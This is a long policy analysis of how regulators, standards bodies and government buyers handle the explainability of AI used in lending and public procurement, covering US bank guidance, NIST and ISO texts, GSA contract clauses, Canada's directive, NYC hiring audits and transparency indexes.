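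Singapore's monetary authority observed in 2024 that there were generally no established methods for explaining the output of generative AI or assessing its fairness. Its principles for AI in finance say that customers should be able to ask about a decision, appeal it and request a review, but most of the guidelines leave customers out. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think model risk management should fill this gap, partly because angry customers can damage a bank's reputation.

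The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published the most detailed advice in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where a system materially affects consumers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use complex ones just to check and refine traditional calculations. It could also deploy a complex system with tools such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are poor, it could consider a simpler model. If it still can't reach the desired level of explainability, it should consider extra guardrails and human oversight, and document them.

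This gives an insurer a sensible order for thinking through the problem. But much of the advice is a list of things to consider, so two insurers could follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The US withdraws its guidance

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main parts of validation but ties them more closely to "materiality", which combines a model's purpose with how much business depends on its output. For an immaterial model, a bank may need to do little more than list it and monitor its performance. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

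Two other changes matter more here. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. It also excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The regulators excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their own risk management to determine the right controls for these systems.

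Under the new guidance, a validator may use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others when it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind it. The guidance doesn't specify which measures to use or what result is acceptable. The OCC also rescinded its 2021 handbook on model risk, which, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, had included the question of whether the explainability of a hard-to-evaluate model was appropriate to its use.

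Under the old ratings, an opaque model faced the strictest demands. Now the bank's statistical credit models can fall under the federal guidance while its language model does not, even if both recommend refusing credit. But regulators can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The bank must also still give refused applicants specific reasons.

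The change can reasonably be defended. SR 11-7 was written for simpler statistical models, and the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that applying it rigidly to language models had slowed thoughtful deployment. But the article also sees a risk in removing a framework without replacing it. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule despite being labelled guidance. If so, banks have lost something more binding than that label suggests. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks still have to face the risks of these systems.

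In April the regulators promised to publish a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December.

By June, bank examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), so these materials may reach more banks than anything from the OCC. The Treasury has also promoted work on AI risk in finance. Its initiatives have produced six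 publications, one of which is industry guidance on explainability, according to *AI Explainability*, an article by the advisory firm Wolf & Company.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Some US agencies have called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order this autumn, so the title doesn't refer to AI beyond human ability. The framework has sixteen components, from privacy to internal audit, and is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

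Its most useful idea is that a bank may classify a system by its possible consequences, how much power the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. On this approach, the newsletter writer in the table above would be rated low-risk and both lending models high-risk.

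Explainability plays a small part in the OCC's framework. It is one of nine factors that could affect a system's risk classification, along with reversibility, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework notes that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. But it creates no requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may still ask questions based on the framework, so a bank would be wise to prepare for them.

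Guidance on outside suppliers, which matters to any bank that rents its model, is also changing. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators have proposed a new text and extended the comment deadline to 16 December. The new guidance will also be non-binding.

### Whether safeguards replace the effort to understand

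The main objection to waivers is that they may remove the reason to learn how a model works. Once the lender has paid for monitoring, a fallback and an outside tester, a study of why its model rejects applications is just an extra expense. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC similarly warned that banks could come to rely on cautious adjustments or extra capital, which the agencies allowed as ways to deal with uncertainty, as a substitute for improving the model.

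Safeguards can also miss problems that understanding the model might reveal. The circuit breaker in the loan example compares this week's refusals with the normal rate. If the model has treated one district unfairly since its first day, the normal rate already includes that unfairness, so it never triggers the circuit breaker. Stability tests have the same weakness, because a model can be consistently unfair.

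Supporters can answer that a strict demand for explanations wouldn't make the bank understand a rented model either, and would probably just lead it to produce more SHAP charts. But the bank can check before launch whether changing only the district changes the decisions, and a supervisor can make this check a condition of the waiver.

A waiver can also be temporary. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. A supervisor could treat opacity the same way by granting a waiver for one use and one model version. The bank would keep an incentive to investigate the model for as long as it held the waiver, because to renew it the bank would have to report what it had learned about the model, which explanation methods it had tried and whether a readable challenger model now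 performed as well.

This reply is convincing only if the supervisor is able and willing to say no. The UAE's rule gives its central bank that power over third-party models, while US regulators no longer criticise banks merely for departing from their guidance. The supervisor also needs expertise, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that training supervisors to assess explanations will be difficult, since even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand. A supervisor that can't judge the renewal file will probably approve it, making the temporary waiver permanent.

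## The case for voluntary standards and contract terms

A supervisor with no measure of how well a model is understood has to judge every waiver case by case. One response is to develop the measure first and legislate later. Supporters of this view argue that a legislature that writes a metric into law now will probably pick a bad one and then struggle to remove it. They think governments should fund research on measurement and publish voluntary guidance, while buyers can demand what they need in their contracts.

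A standards body can correct voluntary guidance without waiting for a legislature to vote. If a legislature had required explanations to pass a stability test in 2018, when researchers proposed the Lipschitz measure, the rule would have penalised LIME despite its accuracy in the later comparison with SHAP and LPI. Banks would have bought software that passed the test, and auditors would have learned to run it, so both would have had a reason to keep the rule by the time anyone noticed the flaw.

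In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared the aim of interpretability research to an MRI scan for AI. He argued that it made no sense to require companies to run such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred light rules under which companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic would be subject to any stricter law, so Amodei has an interest in how AI is regulated. But he also has a commercial reason to want the research to succeed because, as he notes, the opacity of models is a legal obstacle to using them for mortgage decisions.

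In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government accepted that developers don't fully understand how their models work and recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. The defence research agency DARPA would lead it, with help from the National Science Foundation and NIST's AI centre. There is a good economic argument for public funding, because a company that paid for a validated metric would have to share the benefit with its rivals and might find that its own model scored badly. Companies also tend to favour research that is useful soon, as the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team show.

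The weak point in this case is that a government that promises to legislate when the science is ready may wait a very long time. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but his own company's tools still fall short of that.

### What NIST's documents ask for

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is voluntary. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Item 2.9, under Measure, calls for organisations to explain, validate and document their models and to interpret the output in context. NIST's companion playbook suggests using readable models where possible and testing explanations on users before deployment.

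Under item 1.1, organisations select metrics for their most significant risks and document any risk or characteristic that they will not or cannot measure. The bank could meet the item by writing that it has no way to measure whether the language model's explanations are faithful. A supervisor would learn more from that true statement than from a page of SHAP charts.

The second document, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as IR 8312, is more specific. Under its principles, a system should:

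- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs;
- make them understandable to the intended reader;
- make them correctly reflect why it produced the output;
- operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough.

The principle about correct reasons amounts to faithfulness, and NIST separates it from the accuracy of the decision. The bank's model may correctly predict that an applicant will default while the letter gives the wrong reason. NIST acknowledged that researchers had established metrics for accurate decisions but were still developing them for accurate explanations. The principle about limits is easier to apply. In NIST's example, a system that classifies birds should not name a species when shown a picture of an apple. Similarly, the loan system could pass a payslip in an unfamiliar format to an officer instead of guessing.

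IR 8312 also applies the principles to people, whose accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable. This is a fair reason not to hold a model to a standard that loan officers don't meet. But the comparison doesn't help a loan applicant much if both the officer and the model give the wrong reason.

NIST IR 8367 (2021), a psychological study of explainability and interpretability, explains why one explanation rarely suits everybody. It draws on research suggesting that people remember both the exact details of what they read and its gist, and mostly decide using the gist. An engineer repairing the loan system needs the details of its mechanism, which IR 8367 calls explainability, while an applicant needs to know what the result means for her goals, which it calls interpretability. "You owe a lot for someone who has just started a job" may be more useful to her than a list of weights.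 People also differ in how much detail they want.

The generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (2024), adapts the framework to models that produce text and images. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements) and harmful bias, and just over 200 suggested actions. It covers opacity mainly under the risk from components that other companies supply, not as a separate risk. For item 2.9, the profile suggests applying and documenting several explanation techniques. The bank could try counterfactual prompts, which change one fact in an application, or occlusion, which removes part of the text. These techniques resemble the deletion tests described earlier, and the profile doesn't specify what should replace the deleted text or how large an effect has to be.

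The profile also suggests recording facts about a model, including its architecture, the origin and quality of its data, its training methods and the data used to evaluate it. NIST has since started to turn this kind of list into a standard. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, it writes preliminary "zero drafts" with public comments and passes them to private standards bodies. One draft covers documentation of models and datasets. A common template would let the bank compare line by line how two suppliers made their models, but it would not explain why the models refuse applicants.

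None of these texts gives a score or a threshold for explainability. NIST is revising the main framework, and its measurement work this year has mostly been on other topics. In April it released a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure. In July, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), it launched a platform that uses unpublished data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that opened for comment on 24 November, is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. These projects measure what models can do, but they could still help indirectly, because validating an explanation and measuring uplift both require careful experiments with people.

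The essay *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss* welcomes NIST's framework but objects that such texts treat opacity as a documentation problem. A company that rents a model may then complete the required documentation and still overestimate how much it understands. The essay recommends that large developers be responsible for interpretability research and that small customers only have to be open about how they use a model. That division is sensible because small customers can't study parameters they never see, but voluntary guidance can't force a developer to accept it.

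### What the international standards add

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes why different people may want an explanation and which methods might meet their needs. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full standard, but a validator can use it as a catalogue of methods to choose from. ISO/IEC 12792, from the same year, classifies the information a company might disclose about a system, its model, its data and the setting in which people use it. This gives buyers and sellers shared terms, which prevents one cause of contract disputes.

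IEEE 7001, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, comes closest to a score. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several audiences, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual and level 2 is interactive training. At level 3 a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in another situation. At level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user.

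An inspector can check whether such functions exist, so a legislator could already write "level 3" into a rule. But IEEE's working group designed the levels mainly for robots and other autonomous systems. A language model will answer both "why did you refuse?" and "what if the debts were lower?" in fluent English, so the loan system might seem to reach level 4 without any work by the bank. The standard defines transparency in terms of honest information about causes, but it has no test for whether the information is honest, which is difficult to establish for a language model's answers.

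### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to refer to it in a contract. The US government's March 2026 draft clause for buying AI, described below, required suppliers to provide on request "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". A supplier that signs such a term can't refuse on the grounds that the framework is voluntary. A federal contractor that knowingly makes false statements to get paid also risks triple damages under the False Claims Act.

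A law can also protect companies that follow a voluntary standard, an arrangement called a safe harbour. Under the AI law that Texas passed in 2025, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 law, as first passed, offered a similar defence based on NIST's main framework. The European Union's harmonised standards work in much the same way.

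A safe harbour rewards companies for looking for faults that they might otherwise prefer not to know about. However, arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes the framework as a risk management process rather than a fixed set of controls, and users of the profile choose the actions that suit them. The legislature avoids choosing a bad metric, but a court would then have to decide, without any metric, what it means to comply substantially with a list of suggestions.

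Voluntary standards matter more where there are no binding ones. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their new model risk guidance, so a bank that wants to show it took reasonable care in using it for lending has few official documents to rely on besides NIST's.

### What the US government demands as a buyer

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current rules in three memoranda. M-25-21, from April 2025, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. M-25-22, from the same month, covers purchasing and has agencies write data rights, continuing tests and protection against dependence on one supplier into their contracts. M-26-04, from December 2025, deals with large language models. It sets a minimum for what agencies obtain from the supplier:

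- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the supplier made and tested the product;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

Agencies that need more can ask about training, evaluations, controls and any changes other companies have made to the model. OMB advises them against demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. An agency could get answers on all four topics and still learn nothing about why the model gave a particular answer.

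The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, went further in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to systems that reason in steps, look things up or take actions. It required them to give the government a summary of their intermediate steps, the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another, and links to their sources with relevant excerpts. GSA has since replaced the draft. For a loan officer, the excerpts would probably be more useful than the summary, which may be no more faithful than other written reasoning.

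The draft also required suppliers to provide, on request, documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", its known biases and limitations, and the methods used to test it for political bias. The requirement covered only existing commercial documentation. No supplier has a document that explains the logic of a large language model, so the requirement would not have produced such an explanation, despite its wording.

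The draft's testing terms were stronger. The government could run its own benchmarks on the live system at any time, and the supplier had to provide tools to automate them. Before retiring a model, the supplier had to make reasonable efforts to offer its successor alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version.

GSA published a revised draft in June and issued the final clause at the end of September, with effect from 19 October. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It overrides any conflicting terms of service. Suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours and must provide documentation and technical help when compliance depends on how an agency sets up the model.

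Some of the clause's terms are as vague as those in any statute. The government may assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she doesn't know exactly what this means. Suppliers must still provide, on request, documents and test methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of principles from the text. A secret or badly designed benchmark could therefore be as harmful in a contract as in a statute, at least for the supplier.

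### Canada's explanations to the public

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, binds federal departments whether they build a system or buy it. Before a system goes live, the department must complete a questionnaire, whose score determines which of four impact levels applies, and publish the results. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision.

When a department uses a system with a higher impact level to refuse someone a benefit or service, it must explain the refusal in plain language. Under the text as amended in 2023, the explanation covers the system's role in the decision, the data and its source, the criteria and operations applied to the person's data, the output and how to interpret it, and the main factors behind the decision. Where appropriate, it also includes how to challenge the result.

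This is much more than the US terms give anyone outside government. If the lender in the loan case were a Canadian department, the applicant would learn that a language model had recommended refusal, which documents it had read and which factors mattered most. The directive also reserves the government's right to access and test proprietary systems. However, the questionnaire's score measures how much is at stake, and nothing in the directive measures whether the stated factors actually led to the recommendation.

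### Which demands an expert could check

*Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, examines the technical criteria in Canada's directive and in the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, a checklist developed through pilots in the UK and Brazil and work with 200 people. The article is a review and reports no experiment. It considers what a buyer could verify with existing methods if it had all the experts it needed. Its premise is that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection".

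| Demand | What experts can check | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable training data | Quality of labels, outliers, imbalance between known groups | What these figures imply for results; checks on a bought model whose data is secret |
| Monitoring in use | Changes in any metric the buyer has chosen | Which changes matter; watching many metrics at once |
| Explanation of the whole model | Readable models for tables of data | Large models, beyond partial explanations |
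| Explanation of one decision | The smallest change that would reverse it, given a definition of "small" | The definition; text and images |
| Human oversight | Whether the system flags uncertain cases | Stopping people from relying on it too much |

False alarms add up in monitoring, even though it looks like the easiest demand. If the bank watches 20 independent metrics and each gives a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the bank will get at least one false alarm in about 18% of weeks (1 − 0.99^20).

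The problem with "small" is more serious because it affects the letter to the applicant. She has debts of £18,000 and has been in her job for eight months. Suppose the model would approve her if her debts were £11,000 or if she had been in the job for 24 months. If the bank treats £1,000 of debt as equal to one month in the job, reducing her debts is a change of 7 and waiting is a change of 16, so the letter cites her debts. If it treats £1,000 as equal to three months, reducing her debts is a change of 21 and waiting is still 16, so the letter cites her time in the job. Experts can verify either calculation but can't say which is right.

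The World Economic Forum's checklist refers to explaining "exactly how a machine-learning model has arrived at a result". No supplier of a large language model can do that, so a buyer who copies the phrase into a contract will get either no bids or a supplier's promise that it can't keep. Both texts use the word "meaningful", but what counts as a meaningful explanation depends on the task, and the article leaves that to specialists from several fields. It adds that an explanation may be the wrong remedy. Someone who doubts a voice-based COVID test may need an ordinary test instead, and an applicant who doubts the model's income figure may prefer that an officer reread her payslips.

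The article predates much of the recent work on models' internals, but its main gaps remain. It also partly addresses the fear of bad metrics, because a buyer can demand the items in the middle column now and leave the rest to research.

### Whether buyers have enough leverage

A contract can include only terms the supplier accepts, and a few large companies make the best models. The US government is about as strong a buyer as exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* points out that GSA's clause sets the terms for every agency that buys AI through the government's largest commercial marketplace. The changes to the clause between March and October are therefore good evidence of what a buyer can get. The final terms below come mostly from Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

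| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own tests | At any time | Right kept |
| Notice of a change that makes outputs worse | Within 7 days | Within 7 days |
| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Companies further down the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |

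The June draft applied even to model developers that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA had already made concessions by June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-secret exception to the duty to provide documents.

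The suppliers won most on liability and on who is covered, while the government kept its rights to test the model, receive notice and stop using it. A likely reason is that a customer can test a model without learning its maker's secrets. If so, buyers can expect more success asking for tests than for explanations of how a model works internally.

The penalties are weaker than they look. In 2025 GSA announced deals under which OpenAI and Anthropic charged agencies $1 for a year's use of their chatbots. On a $1 order, the cap on removal costs would be 25 cents. Losing government business would hurt a supplier more, but excluding a supplier also hurts the government. GSA's March draft followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup" between the government and Anthropic, which left agencies with one fewer leading supplier.

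A private bank has much less bargaining power than GSA. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause but not assume they have the same power. The clause provides for notice of changes, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. These terms would cost a supplier little and be valuable to the bank. Suppose the system handles 25 applications a week from one district and recommends refusing 20% of them, and the new version would recommend refusing 25%. In a 30-day trial on new applications, the bank would expect about 27 refusals from the district instead of 21, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If it reran the past year's 1,300 applications from the district on the new version, it would expect 325 refusals instead of 260, a difference that would hardly ever arise by chance. Early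 access therefore matters more than a long trial, provided the bank has kept its old files and may lawfully reuse them.

If competition law allows it, banks could also negotiate together, as agencies in effect do through GSA. A bank could instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. It could then keep one version for as long as it liked and let outside researchers examine the internals, although the training data might still be secret.

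Even a bank with plenty of bargaining power will use it to protect itself. It will ask for uptime, data security and low prices, and perhaps for tests of accuracy. It has less reason to ask whether the model penalises applicants from poor districts, since the answer could be used against it in court. An applicant the bank refuses is not a party to the contract and usually can't enforce it. The bank has reason to negotiate on her behalf mainly when a law makes it answerable for how it treats her.

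## Whether disclosure duties reveal anything

Many of the rules described so far are based on the assumption that outsiders will learn something useful if companies have to write things down and disclose them. Researchers have tested this assumption on several sets of real documents, and it has mostly held up poorly. The results also suggest why some duties produce more information than others.

### Hiring audits in New York City

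New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor to test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also post the results and tell applicants about the tools. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.76. By a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

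For the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

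The study could not establish that any of the roughly 95% of employers for which it found no audit had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other considerations. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring. If the researchers found no audit, the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

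The published audits probably also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. That can be a sensible choice for an employer, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on its own audit could cost much more.

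Suppose that 60 of 100 audited tools score above 0.8. If employers publish half of the good results and one in twenty of the bad ones, the public will see 30 good audits and 2 bad ones, and might conclude that 94% of tools pass. (These numbers are invented.)

More audits appeared later, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 covering 116 audits.

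The city did little to find the missing ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The department also handled complaints inconsistently and did little checking on its own initiative, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

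The law may have changed some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city. But the published documents don't show whether discrimination in hiring has fallen.

### Scoring AI companies on what they publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the New York problem because its researchers choose which companies to score, and a company that doesn't disclose an item loses the point whatever its reason. "Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model". The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), was meant to provide evidence for a debate that lacked data and to encourage companies to share more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third and latest edition.

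Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. In 2025, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Two researchers score every company separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of scores at the first attempt. Companies can then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score in 2025 by almost 10 points.

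| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The index itself caused part of the rise in 2024. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that companies can publish more than they normally do.

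The fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret and is a poor measure of how much secrecy increased. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between 2 and 6. But the researchers had made the test harder. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. They also scored several companies for the first time, and only 7 of the 13 companies submitted reports, compared with all 14 the year before. Those seven averaged about 54, and the other six about 25. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

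The 2025 scores are more informative about what companies leave out. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models can do, but only two published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four published risk evaluations when they released their models, and only IBM's could be repeated. No company adequately disclosed how much of the test material was in its model's training data, so a reader can't tell how much a high test score reflects memorization.

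A high total doesn't necessarily mean that the company knows a lot about its model, because on some indicators a company can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. This is a reasonable way to reward honesty, but it doesn't give the information to a bank that needs it.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and training summaries

California and the EU now require large developers to write safety frameworks, whose usefulness depends on how specific they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much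 of the shortfall was not due to immature science.

Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. These phrases matter more now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, because if a company promised only to consider a pause, it is hard to show that it broke that promise. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company with a brief framework could score badly.

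In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. The institute judged that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

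System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, can also be long without being complete. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that compares 28 of them, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, nearly two hours of reading. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that these reports generally left out basic facts about the model, and they gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information such as model size and architecture. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to score how completely developers report their tests, warns that a complete report can describe a bad test.

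The EU's public summaries of training data better indicate what a fixed format can do. The AI Office published a template for them in July 2025, so readers can compare each answer with the question. Days after the Office gained its enforcement powers, AIAL, a Dublin research group, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries and thought about 20 more models needed one. The group mostly graded the summaries C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

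The template asks which web domains the provider collected data from, but no provider had named any websites. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, though the contents differ between versions. Some wrote that they "may" filter out illegal content, so a reader couldn't tell whether they had. The summaries were also very hard to find. AIAL's grades depend on its own reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But anyone can verify that a provider left a question unanswered, which was impossible with the missing audits in New York.

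### What a reader can check about a model's workings

None of the index's 100 indicators covers whether anyone understands how the model reaches its outputs. The closest covers whether users can see a model's written reasoning. A reader can easily check whether that reasoning is available, but not whether it reflects how the model reached its output.

The safety frameworks don't reveal much either. Interpretability would probably matter most for the risk of losing control of a model, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies' measures against this risk mostly described open research questions.

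Some developers publish findings about a model's internals, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, but customers can't repeat the work because they have no access to the model's activations. An outside expert could repeat such a study on an open-weight model if the developer also published its tools and prompts. For most commercial models, a reader can at best check whether the developer reports examining the model's internals, which tools it reports using, and whether it names an outside evaluator.

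### Two older systems of self-reporting

Environmental regulators have relied on companies' own measurements for decades, and *Null Compliance* cites several studies that found false data from polluters and their auditors. One is a field experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

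This result is encouraging for disclosure, but the researchers could recheck the auditors' work only because chimney smoke can be measured. An AI regulator could similarly recheck an impact ratio or an error rate, but not a claim that an explanation is faithful.

The record of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, is closer to the problem of interpretability. Since the late 1990s, laboratories have evaluated products at seven levels of assurance. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product's design, documents and tests more thoroughly, not that the product is harder to break into. Critics have long complained that manufacturers spend heavily on paperwork for the evaluators and that certification reveals little about real attacks. Windows 2000, for example, received a certificate at the fourth level in 2002, and the Blaster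 worm spread through a flaw in it the following year. One failure doesn't prove certification is useless, since uncertified products fail too. The countries in the scheme later shifted towards shared requirements and more specific tests for each type of product, which suggests they took the criticism seriously.

### Which features went with better disclosure

The clearest difference between these systems is whether silence means anything.

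| Duty | Who decides whether it applies | What researchers found | What a missing disclosure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | In practice, the employer | 18 audits among 391 employers | Possibly nothing |
| EU training summaries | The law, for nearly all providers | 39 summaries, about 20 missing | Probably a breach |
| California data brokers' figures | The law, for all data brokers | 9% complete | A breach |

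California requires the data brokers in the last row, companies that trade in personal information, to publish how many requests they receive from consumers in each of five categories. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that only 9% had published all five figures, and that just over 50% had published even the most commonly reported one. The last check was only 45 days after the July 2025 deadline, so some brokers may have been late rather than unwilling to comply, but they had known about the duty for more than three years. The clear rule and short list of figures made breaches easy to count but did not prevent them.

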